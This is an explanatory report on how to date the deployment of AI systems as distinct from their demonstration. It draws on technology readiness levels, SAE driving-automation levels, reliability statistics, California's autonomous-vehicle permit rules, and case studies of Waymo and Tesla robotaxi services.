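# When an AI capability counts as deployed rather than demonstrated

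## What "demonstrated" and "deployed" can mean

Developers demonstrate an AI capability when they show that a system can do a task. They deploy it when people begin to use the system for that task in earnest. Years can pass between the two, and companies, regulators and forecasters draw the line in different places. The line matters because a legal duty may start on the day of deployment, and the outcome of a bet on when self-driving cars will arrive depends on how the bet defines arrival.

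Two well-informed people could agree on the facts and still date the start of driverless passenger transport decades apart, because they disagree about which conditions count. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering body's reference text on automated driving, vehicles without drivers have carried people around enclosed courses for many decades, as people movers and airport shuttles. One person dates driverless transport from those shuttles. The other objects that a shuttle on a fixed course behind barriers never encounters a cyclist, and dates it from the first service on open city streets.

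### Stages between a showing and everyday use

A *demonstration* shows that a system can do a task under conditions its developer or tester chose. The setting can be real. NASA's *NPR 7123.1D*, the agency's systems engineering directive, lists the Mars Pathfinder rover as a technology demonstration even though the rover worked on Mars, because the flight tested a design for later small rovers.

A *pilot* is real use that the organiser limits in advance, by number of users, place, time or purpose, to learn from it. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome release notes*, on 16 September 2025 the company widened access to its browser agent, software that clicks and types on web pages for a user, to 10,000 subscribers of its Max plan. The number of users was limited, but they could give the agent long, multi-step jobs.

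In *supervised deployment*, the system is in real use, but a person must watch it or approve its output before or while the output takes effect. A coding assistant works this way when a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it. So does a car that steers and brakes itself while the driver keeps watching the road.

*Limited release* means that only selected outside users have access, through invitations, previews or partner programmes. In Google Cloud's Early access stage, for example, a closed group of testers joins by invitation and may have to sign confidentiality terms. *General availability* means that anyone who meets ordinary terms can use a product, without an invitation or a waiting list. Google Cloud uses the term for products that are open to all customers, ready for production use and, where applicable, covered by a service-level agreement, a contractual promise about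 performance. *Internal use* means that a developer uses its own system for real work and gives outsiders no access.

The categories overlap. A pilot is often a limited release too, and a supervised system can be on general sale. Companies also choose their own labels and change them. Google Cloud's *And then there were two* (2020) explains that in October 2020 the company cut its launch stages from four (Early Access, Alpha, Beta and General Availability) to two (Preview and General Availability). A timeline that dates products by their labels will show a break that month because of the renaming. Google Cloud defines Preview mainly by what it doesn't promise at that stage, a service-level agreement and technical support. A preview is therefore not necessarily limited to a small, hand-picked group, and two products "in preview" at different companies can differ enormously in reach.

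### Five questions that vary independently

It is natural to read these stages as a ladder, with a system climbing from demonstration to general availability and counting as more deployed at each rung. That reading fails because the stages mix answers to at least five questions:

1. **Who may use the system?** The developer's staff, invited customers, or anyone who pays.
2. **Under what conditions does it run?** Certain streets, certain weather, certain kinds of patient or task.
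3. **Who supervises it?** A person who approves every output, a person on call, or nobody.
4. **On what legal footing does it operate?** A testing permit, a full licence, a medical regulator's clearance, or no specific permission. California, for one, writes its own definition of deployment into its rules for driverless cars.
5. **How much do people use it, and how reliably does it work?**

Coding assistants are far along on some of these and not on others. Anyone can subscribe to one, and a great many programmers have. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe that the assistants were widely adopted despite imperfect reliability, and they attribute this to the person who reviews the output before it takes effect. In their judgement, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but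 an unacceptable autonomous system. The airport shuttle, by contrast, needs no driver and any traveller may board it, but it cannot leave its course. Which of the two is "more deployed" depends on which question is being asked.

Use and reliability belong together in the list because estimating reliability requires a record of use. Ten reported accidents could come from a dangerous service or a very large one, so the count must be divided by exposure to give a failure rate. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest measuring exposure in miles, task-hours or calls to software tools, and find that developers and operators rarely record it. They also hold that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure and a statement of the conditions it covers, so the second question applies here too.

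### Technology readiness levels

Forecasters of artificial general intelligence have their own stages, but engineers have long had a general-purpose scale of technological maturity that comes from spaceflight. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* traces it to NASA researcher Stan Sadin, who conceived a seven-level version in 1974. The levels were not formally defined until 1989, and the current nine-level version dates from the 1990s.

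In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted the scale to software that learns from data. They complained that teams train and test models on a handful of tidy datasets and then put them straight into products, skipping the stages where failures would show. They added a level for pure theory at the bottom, bringing the total to ten.

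| Level | NASA | Machine learning version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | First principles: ideas and mathematics, often without data |
| 1 | Report of basic principles | Small experiments on sample data |
| 2 | Formulation of a concept or application | Proof of principle in a simulated setting |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Prototype-quality code |
| 4 | Component test in a laboratory | Proof of concept on real data from a possible application |
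| 5 | Component test in a relevant environment | Handover from research to a product team |
| 6 | Prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | Product-quality code for a particular use |
| 7 | Prototype demonstration in the operational environment | Integration into existing production systems |
| 8 | Qualification of the final system by test and demonstration | Tests of the final form under expected conditions |
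| 9 | Successful operation of the final system in a mission | Deployment, with monitoring and updates |

A "relevant environment" in NASA's sense reproduces the part of the real setting that puts the most stress on the new technology, such as cold or vibration. The Pathfinder rover is at level 7, and so is a robotic leak detector that flew to the International Space Station as a demonstrator. The detector moved from demonstration to use when operators needed to find an ammonia leak and used it to locate the likely source. Level 8 describes a finished system that may never have done its job. NASA's examples are the Cassini and Galileo spacecraft after they had qualified but before they flew.

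The machine learning version is more explicit that the word at the top of the scale is ambiguous. At level 6, Lavin and colleagues warn that "deploying" can mean either giving people access internally, mostly a company's own data scientists, or putting a model in an application that real users depend on. They want teams to write down which they intend before going further. They also rate a whole system at the level of its least mature part.

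Neither scale measures adoption. The directive's criterion for level 9 is documented results from mission operations, which a single spacecraft can supply, so a technology can be at level 9 with one user or a hundred million. NASA's popular account nevertheless describes the levels as running to "the full deployment of a product in the marketplace". *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) lists separate scales for human readiness, manufacturing and commercialisation.

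The levels also don't indicate how a system is supervised. Lavin and colleagues ask teams to keep a summary card for each technology, and their example card, for a tool that helps to examine brain tissue, requires a human expert in the loop. That requirement appears under intended use and isn't reflected in the card's level, which is 4.

The two scales treat updates to a deployed system differently. Suppose an engineer proposes a major improvement to a fuel cell that already works in space. In NASA's account, the improvement starts again at level 1 while the original design stays at 9. This suits hardware, where old and new designs exist side by side, but not an online service, whose developer may replace the model every few weeks and move all the users across. Lavin and colleagues require any change to a component of the deployed version to go back to level 7 or earlier. Taken literally,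 their rule means that a frequently updated product moves back and forth between levels 7 and 9 for as long as it exists, and that the date it "reached level 9" applies to only one version.

### Driving levels and the operational design domain

The standard vocabulary for cars centres on supervision. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to who performs the *dynamic driving task*, the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. The task does not include choosing the destination. Another role, the *fallback*, is to take over or bring the car safely to a stop after a failure or when the car leaves the conditions it can handle. Current disputes concern levels 2 to 5.

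| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who must respond when the system requests it | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

The largest practical difference in driving automation is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the human is still driving, because they must supervise throughout. At level 3 they may look away but must stay ready to take over. From level 4 upwards, a person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep.

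The last column refers to the *operational design domain*, which is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to drive itself. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A *geofence*, a map boundary outside which a service does not run, is often the most visible part of the domain, but rain or darkness can also stop a service. A small domain does not prove that the technology is weak, because the manufacturer may have set it with revenue or risk in mind.

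A level therefore means little without its domain. The airport shuttle is level 4 because it handles everything itself, which is comparatively easy in its domain. A level 3 car that copes with mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is technically much harder to build. For this reason, SAE International insists that the levels name different divisions of labour and do not imply a ranking by merit or sophistication, or an order of deployment.

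Two further rules cause confusion outside the profession. The first is that the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, so testing cannot determine the level. A prototype designed for level 4 is still level 4 while a test driver supervises every mile, so "a level 4 car is on the road" can be true even if the car never drives unsupervised. The second rule separates remote assistance from remote driving. In *remote assistance*, a vehicle that meets something it cannot resolve, such as unannounced roadworks, gets advice or a new path from a person elsewhere and continues to drive itself. In *remote driving*, the remote person steers or brakes in real time, and SAE International does not count that as automation. Kim (2026) criticises the standard for addressing technical experts when journalists and the public also use its levels. A revision has been under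 way since August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project entry at DIN, the German standards institute.

### What a success establishes about reliability

A level or a launch date can record that a system worked, but one success gives very little information about how often it works. If a system succeeds at a task only one time in five, a team that films ten independent attempts still has an 89% chance of recording at least one genuine success.

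Researchers who test AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, use two measures to distinguish occasional from consistent success. Under *pass@k*, a task counts as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds; under *pass^k*, all of them must. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each of five independent attempts scores 99.97% on the first measure and 33% on the second. The first may be enough for a developer preparing a demonstration, but a customer who needs the task done every day depends on the second.

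Ordinary work also strings tasks together. If a system succeeds at each task 95% of the time, the probability that it completes 20 independent tasks in a row is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or about 36%. At 99% per task the figure rises to 82%. To get through 20 in a row 95% of the time, the system would need a success rate of about 99.74% per task, roughly one failure in 390. Nobody watching a single task could tell a 95% system from a 99.74% one, though the difference may decide whether its owner can leave it alone for an afternoon.

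The 36% figure assumes that failures are independent. A system with a 95% success rate could complete as many as 95% of its runs of 20 if its failures were concentrated in the same runs, and none if every run contained exactly one failure. Pan and colleagues caution against multiplying reliabilities in systems of several agents unless evidence supports independence, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together. Assuming independence can also make a system look more reliable than it is. Two checkers that each miss 5% of mistakes would jointly miss only 0.25% if they were independent, but the full 5% if they had the same blind spots.

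Repeated trials suggest that the problem is practical. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if a model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time; four successes out of five give 0.36. Consistency was low for every model, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose quickly. The study used only two benchmarks, and a different supporting program around the models might have produced other scores. Still, when a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task, users cannot simply learn which tasks to avoid.

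A record with no failures only puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate. Surgeons faced this problem before AI developers did, when they reported series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), written for those surgeons, describes the *rule of three*: after *n* trials with no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, and for small *p* the solution is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

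At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%. A system that fails 3% of the time would complete 20 independent tasks in a row only 54% of the time. Ruling out a rate above one failure per million miles takes about three million miles without a failure. A single successful demonstration rules out only failure rates above 95%.

Even these limits hold only if the trials resemble the conditions of use and the system stays the same. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability is valid only while the conditions behind it remain materially unchanged, and that a new model, prompt or tool requires new tests of whatever it affects. A developer that has run 3,000 trials without a failure can put the failure rate below one in a thousand, but it cannot assume the same limit holds after it replaces the model.

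## Waymo in California, where permits define deployment

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, needs permission from two state agencies to do business in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether cars may drive themselves on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether those cars may carry passengers and charge them. Both agencies issue permits with "deployment" in the name. For part of 2023, Waymo's driverless service in San Francisco was a pilot under the commission's rules, although the company already held a deployment permit from the DMV.

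### How the rules define deployment

The California DMV announced rewritten rules on 28 April 2026. Trucking Dive reported that they ended a ban on driverless trucks of 10,001 pounds or more. They also changed what deployment means. The DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the final text for deployed vehicles, defines deployment as operating an autonomous vehicle on public roads outside a testing programme that the department has authorised.

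The old definition had more parts. Under the 2018 section in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, a vehicle counted as deployed if members of the public operated it, or if a company ran it for sale, lease or paid transport or otherwise made it commercially available outside a testing programme. The department struck out all of these conditions in a draft that marks each deletion, California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025). Officials call the old wording "overly long and complex" in California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) and say they want to make the boundary between testing and everything else clear to companies.

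The definition of deployment therefore depends on the definition of testing. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for test vehicles, a separate document with the same title, defines testing as operation on public roads by a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees to assess, demonstrate and validate the system. A demonstration on a California street is therefore legally a kind of testing. Members of the public may ride in a test vehicle, but the manufacturer may not accept compensation for the ride from them or anyone else.

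The commercial test therefore still applies, but indirectly, through the permit. A company can carry strangers around San Francisco in cars with no driver and still be testing, as long as the rides are free. To charge for them, it must leave the testing programme and obtain a deployment permit. Under that permit, a car legally counts as deployed even when it is driving empty to its next customer.

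The definition doesn't set a minimum level of performance. It applies to vehicles at SAE levels 3 to 5, so it excludes systems that require the driver to keep watching the road. This exclusion matters for Tesla's status in the state. The California DMV doesn't have to accept the level a manufacturer claims, and may consult demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage when it decides whether a vehicle is autonomous. SAE International, by contrast, bases the level on the manufacturer's design intent.

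### What a company must show to get the permit

A company has to show performance in its permit application. The first requirement is that it has driven a certain distance in autonomous mode on public roads, across the entire operational design domain in which it intends to operate.

| Vehicle | Miles before testing without a driver | Miles before deployment without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Light vehicle | 50,000 with a test driver | 50,000 driverless |
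| Low-speed vehicle (25 mph at most) | 10,000 with a test driver | 10,000 driverless |
| Heavy goods vehicle | 500,000 with a test driver | 500,000 with a test driver and 500,000 driverless |

Truck makers may drive many of their test miles in other states, but they must drive at least 100,000 driverless miles in California. A light vehicle that always needs someone in the driver's seat, such as a level 3 car, can qualify for deployment after 50,000 miles with a test driver.

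The California DMV says it based the minimum for light vehicles on the mileage of companies that had already won driverless testing permits, and the minimum for trucks on fleets that had tested elsewhere. It did not derive either figure from a target accident rate. Officials say that meeting the minimum shows a company has enough experience to apply, and that they will not rely on it alone.

Driving 50,000 miles without a collision is weak evidence that a newcomer drives as well as Waymo does now. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the utilities commission's data for July to September 2026 to put Waymo's collision rate at 6.0 per million miles, counting any contact, however minor. At that rate, a company would average 0.3 collisions in 50,000 miles and have about a 74% chance of none. A system with ten times the collision rate would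 average three, but would still have about a 5% chance of none. Driving that distance can reveal a very bad system, and it exposes the cars to the streets they will work on.

The rest of the application matters more. In it, the company must describe its *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The description includes how the company tests the software, how it supports cars remotely and what it does after a crash. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* acknowledges that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so companies must explain which standards and methods they used and why the evidence supports their claims, though they don't have to submit all of that evidence. The department may ask outside experts to review the argument.

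The company must also declare the operational design domain and certify that its vehicles are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside it. It tells local authorities which roads the cars will use, at what times, and on what date deployment will begin. The California DMV approves the application if the paperwork is complete and the testing satisfies officials that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk". There is no numerical pass mark, so two companies with quite different crash rates could both hold the permit.

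A deployment permit covers a particular way of operating. A company needs new approval before it can move into new territory, use a new type of road, raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, run at new hours, add a vehicle model or remove a restriction such as one on bad weather. For a light vehicle, these changes usually also require another 25,000 test miles. New driving software is not on the list unless it brings one of these changes. Under Lavin and colleagues' readiness scale, a product with a changed component would return to level 7 or earlier, whereas California requires the manufacturer to certify that it will keep the software up to date. The deployment permit has no expiry date, but testing permits last two years.

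When the California DMV rewrote its rules, it stopped requiring companies to report every *disengagement*, meaning each time a test vehicle left autonomous mode. Journalists had used the totals to rank companies. The DMV dropped the reports because test drivers often take over for routine or precautionary reasons, which made the count a poor measure of safety. Companies that test with a driver must now report takeovers that follow a system failure. Those that test without one must report immobilisations, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it.

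### Four permits for carrying passengers

To carry passengers, a company needs permission from the utilities commission as well as a DMV permit. The commission created two pilot permits in 2018 and two deployment permits in 2020, on top of the ordinary charter licence that a limousine firm holds.

| Commission permit | Person at the wheel | Fares | DMV permit it builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Yes | No | Testing with a driver |
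| Driverless pilot | No | No | Driverless testing |
| Drivered deployment | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| Driverless deployment | No | Yes | Deployment without a driver |

The commission distinguishes pilots from deployments by whether passengers pay, regardless of whether a driver is present. A taxi that charges fares can be "deployed" even if a safety driver keeps both hands on the wheel for the whole trip, while a driverless car that takes the public across the city for free is a "pilot". Neither label indicates how many people can get a ride.

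The two agencies also move at different speeds. The DMV approved driverless operation by Waymo across much of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California in November 2025. The commission did not approve passenger service over a similar territory, 18 counties in all, until mid-August 2026. For the nine months in between, Waymo had the DMV's permission to deploy in San Diego but not the commission's.

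### Seven dates for one company

Because each of these thresholds is a reasonable meaning of "deployed", Waymo has no single deployment date.

| Event taken as deployment | Date and place | What still limited the service |
|---|---|---|
| First passenger trip on a public road with no one able to take over | October 2015, Austin, Texas | One invited passenger, in a prototype from Google's self-driving car project, Waymo's predecessor |
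| First riders from the public | April 2017, Phoenix area | Selected riders, with a safety driver |
| First driverless rides open to the general public | October 2020, Phoenix area | One suburban service area |
| First DMV deployment permit | September 2021, San Francisco and San Mateo counties | A safety driver at the wheel |
| First paid driverless rides in San Francisco | August 2023 | A waiting list |
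| End of the San Francisco waiting list | June 2024 | A geofence around the service area |
| Commission approval for 18 Californian counties | August 2026 | A gradual launch, with much of the area not yet served |

The dates span almost eleven years. The 2015 trip was a demonstration, even though the passenger, Steve Mahan, was blind and rode alone in a car without a steering wheel.

The September 2021 permit was the first to officially use the word "deployment", though a person still sat at the wheel. Residents of Phoenix had already been riding in driverless Waymos for eleven months, because Arizona had no comparable permit. A forecaster who resolved a question by the regulator's label would have dated San Francisco's deployment nearly three years before an ordinary resident could download the app and order a car. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had to settle distinctions of this kind for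 his dated predictions.

Most people want to know when a stranger could get a driverless taxi in San Francisco by paying for it. The best answer is June 2024, when Waymo reached what this report calls general availability within a geofence. For someone studying revenue, the right date is August 2023, when Waymo could first sell driverless rides there.

### Rides, empty miles and the map

By the autumn of 2026, the scale of Waymo's service in California had made the argument over its starting date less important. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than in September 2025. Hubbard identifies it as Waymo's busiest month in California. Waymo completed 4.08 million rides there from July to September, 3% fewer than in the previous quarter, because July and August were slow.

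Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the summer quarter, 18% more than in the quarter before, even though the number of rides fell. This happened because the share of miles driven with no rider aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Some of that driving is unavoidable, since a taxi has to reach its next customer, but miles with no ride assigned rose by half in three months. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, been preparing for new territory, or run inefficiently while freeways were only partly back in use. The data do not show which explanation is right.

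The empty miles count in full when measuring exposure to risk, because a pedestrian faces the same car whether or not anyone is in the back seat, but they hardly count when measuring how much people depend on the service. Autonomous miles grew strongly over a quarter in which Waymo served fewer customers.

The reported area is even easier to misread, because a census tract can be listed without a single ride having started there. Waymo's filing lists 6,298 tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five counties a quarter earlier. The new list matches the area the commission approved in August, and the public version redacts the number of trips in each tract, so readers can't tell how much the service grew. Hubbard treats the list as a statement of intent, and Waymo itself said the expansion would be gradual.

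City counts have a similar weakness. In September 2026, some sources counted 13 Waymo cities and others 14. Counts could differ by one depending on whether they include a launch limited to invited riders, or whether they treat two neighbouring cities that share a service area as one. "City" is a poor unit for a forecast unless the question specifies who must be able to ride there and how much of the city the service must cover.

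### Whether remote assistance makes a car less than driverless

Critics object that a taxi that calls a person for help is not driverless, and that the company has only moved the driver to an office. The objection grew stronger in November 2023, when Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Waymo's rival Cruise, said remote staff were assisting Cruise's cars 2% to 4% of the time.

California's rules distinguish remote driving from remote assistance in the same way SAE International does, and only remote drivers need an individual permit. The California DMV explains that it first proposed permits for assistants too, but dropped the requirement after companies pointed out that assistants do not drive. Waymo describes its remote staff as assistants who answer questions sent by the car, which remains in control and can reject their suggestions.

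The same rules treat a car as driverless if nobody is driving it, but they assume that people will still watch over the fleet. To deploy without a driver, a company must certify that the car has a communication link for requesting help and that the company continuously monitors both the link and the car. Since July 2026, it must also certify that its staff will answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

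The commission's data show roughly how much help the cars need. From July to September 2026, Waymo recorded 161,824 stops in which its remote team helped a car. Hubbard calculates that this is about 4 per 100 rides, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles.

The rate of stops for help per mile did not change from the previous quarter, but the rate per ride rose by about a fifth, from roughly 3.3 to 4 per 100, because the cars drove more miles for fewer rides. A critic could use this filing to report that Waymo's cars had become more dependent on people, even though Waymo could use it to report no change. The per-mile rate is the better guide to the technology, since empty cars need help too. The per-ride rate includes stops by empty cars, so it overstates how often passengers experienced one. The average ride with a passenger aboard was 4.25 miles long, so if the stops fell evenly across all miles, about one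 ride in 48 would have included one.

How long the help lasts also matters. If each stop took a full minute of someone's time and the cars averaged 15 miles per hour, assistance would have occupied about 0.12% of driving time, and on average between one and two people would have been busy helping the entire Californian fleet. Both assumptions are guesses, and a count of stops may miss advice that a car received while moving. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be hard to argue that the remote staff were driving the cars.

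An average does not show what happens when every car needs guidance at once. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions, some long enough to block traffic. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo replied that its cars could already treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and had driven through more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm before they went ahead. This was a sensible precaution when only the occasional light failed, but with a large part of the city dark, so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed and cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo said it would give the cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed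 more decisively.

The reply is plausible, but it answers only part of the objection. If the cars crossed thousands of dark junctions, their driving ability was not the main cause of the failure. But the service still depended on people being available to help, most of all when stationary cars would cause the city the most trouble. Requests for help tend to cluster. California averaged about 1,760 stops a day in the summer of 2026, which is manageable when they are spread out but not when hundreds come within a few minutes.

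Waymo's cars are driverless under the SAE levels and Californian law, but they are not yet independent of people. A level 4 system must be able to reach a *minimal risk condition* without human help. The California DMV defines that as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car standing at a dark junction may well satisfy the definition while a fire engine waits behind it. The stop also wouldn't count as an immobilisation under the testing rules if the car drove off once someone had answered its request for help. A city planning for an earthquake should care more about the cars' dependence on people than about whether they formally count as driverless.

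### How a deployed service can go backwards

Deployment can shrink after it begins, although timelines usually treat it as a point that a technology passes once. Cruise, which General Motors owned, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, more than a year before Waymo did. On 10 August 2023, the utilities commission voted to let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. Within days, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

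On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The commission suspended its passenger permits too. In one day, Cruise went from being allowed to run a paid driverless service in California to being allowed only to test with a driver at the wheel. It soon stopped driverless operations across the country, and in December 2024 General Motors ended its funding for robotaxis.

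A forecaster who recorded in August 2023 that two companies had deployed driverless taxis in San Francisco was right, but by the end of October only one company was still operating them. A prediction of "two companies by the end of 2023" would have come true if its resolution criteria required only a launch, but not if they required both services to be running on the last day of the year.

Under the 2026 rules, the California DMV can restrict a deployment without withdrawing the permit. It can cut the number of cars, shrink the area, shorten the hours, or require a test driver or other support staff in the vehicle. If it required a test driver in every car, the company would still hold a deployment permit, but its customers would no longer have a driverless taxi.

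A company can also scale back its service without being ordered to. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. It halted them in the spring of 2026 and began gradually restoring access at the end of July, more than two months later. Its California taxis kept running on ordinary streets during the pause. A count of permits would not have shown the change, but passengers could no longer take the fastest route across the region.

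According to Hubbard, Waymo's weekly rides in California fell from a peak of 330,400 in April to about 315,000 in June and an average of around 288,000 over July and August, then jumped to 357,000 in September. The average ride lengthened from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third. The timing fits the loss and return of freeway access, but a bigger service area and more airport trips could also have made rides longer, and freeways were back for only part of the third quarter.

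## Tesla's Robotaxi and the question of who is supervising

Tesla has sold rides under the name Robotaxi since June 2025. At first an employee supervised from the front passenger seat. Early in 2026 some supervision moved to a following car, and by that autumn most of the cars in Texas and Florida ran with no Tesla employee aboard. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a human driver still sits at the wheel. The start date of Tesla's driverless service therefore depends on whether a ride counts as driverless when an employee supervises from the passenger seat or from a following car.

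### Where the supervisor was

Tesla opened the service in Austin, Texas, with 10 to 12 Model Y cars, as Kothari recounts in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The driver's seat was empty, but a human monitor sat in the passenger seat. The monitor had no steering wheel or pedals but could tell the car to stop, so this was supervised deployment.

Tesla began taking monitors out of the cars on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by Brad Munchen, an analyst critical of the company. Reports of the first rides without monitors described a second Tesla following behind. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said at the time that a few unsupervised cars would run among others that still carried monitors.

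The mileage suggests that only a few cars were driving unsupervised. Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles by 22 July, or about 2,100 a day since January. If a busy taxi covers 100 to 200 miles a day, that would take 10 to 20 cars. As late as 20 August, Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* only that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously.

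By early September, most Robotaxi operations outside the Bay Area had no monitor. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) lists Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa as cities with unsupervised service. On 3 September, Tesla put its first Cybercabs into paid service in Austin. The Cybercab is a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not take over in an emergency.

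January 2026 is a fair date for Tesla's first rides without an employee in the car, but those rides were the start of a pilot. A forecaster asking when Tesla ran a driverless fleet should use late summer.

Fleet counts also vary, partly because they measure different things. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Tesla's October figure of more than 300 Cybercabs operating in Austin and gives more than 1,000 registered in Texas by December. Kothari cites a total of over 1,300 vehicles of both models from Robotaxi Tracker, a site that combines public data with users' sightings. Registered cars may be parked, and a tracker's total can include cars that no longer carry passengers.

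Service area, as a measure of deployment, has the same weakness. Tesla's Austin zone grew from 443 to 689 square miles at the start of December, but IT之家 notes that enthusiasts could not order a car everywhere inside it.

### When a remote operator drives

Unlike Waymo's remote staff, who only give advice, Tesla's sometimes drive the cars. By October 2026, five crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, described a Tesla robotaxi that crashed while a remote operator was driving. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) points out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. That is true, but a takeover that ends well produces no crash report. The five crashes could have come from six takeovers or from 50,000, so the data can't show how risky takeovers are.

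Motorhead found from the written accounts that in four of the five cases the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. Three of the five happened after Tesla began removing monitors. In two reports, Tesla left the remote operator out of the field that records who was driving, so anyone counting by that field will find only three cases. Motorhead also searched more than 2,700 reports filed since 2021 by Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and found none in which a remote person was driving at the time of the crash.

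Motorhead concedes that these crashes do not disqualify Tesla's system from level 4. A level 4 car must be able to stop safely by itself, and in most of these cases the car had apparently already stopped. The crashes do show that the service needed people to drive some of its cars out of trouble.

### California, where the same company runs no autonomous service

Tesla has carried paying passengers in the Bay Area since the summer of 2025 under an ordinary charter permit. A Tesla employee sits in the driver's seat and supervises the company's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Because the software is a level 2 system, the car does not meet California's definition of an autonomous vehicle. The utilities commission therefore says that Tesla operates no autonomous vehicle service in the state.

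The person in the car is legally the driver, though James describes them as a safety monitor whom California requires. To present the software as level 4 and keep charging fares, Tesla would need deployment permits from both state agencies, even with a human at the wheel.

The classification also determines what the public learns. Waymo must give the commission regular data on its trips, miles, collisions and stops for remote help. Tesla's charter permit does not require this, so nobody can use the commission's data to compare the two companies on the same San Francisco streets or to find out how often Tesla's drivers have to intervene.

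City counts change too. *Tesla Opens Orders for Cybercab* (Herger, 2026) listed eight Robotaxi cities in November, all in Texas and Florida. San Francisco is not on the list, although passengers there could hail a Tesla through the company's app at the time.

### What the federal government requires companies to report

Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. The order also covers driver assistance, but the version in force from June 2025 has different rules for the two.

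| | Driver assistance (level 2) | Automated driving (levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| When the system counts as in use | At any time from 30 seconds before the crash | The same |
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Lighter crash | No report | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 |

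If a Tesla Robotaxi in Austin scrapes a parked van, causing $1,500 of damage and no injuries, the crash enters the federal record because Tesla reports its Robotaxis there as automated vehicles. The same crash in San Francisco would not, because the car's system there counts as driver assistance. The missing reports therefore do not show that the cars drive more safely in California.

The 30-second window may also explain why Tesla marked its system as "verified engaged" in all five remote-driving reports, although a person was driving. The entry would be correct under the order if the software had been active shortly before the operator took over. Either way, it does not show who was in control at impact.

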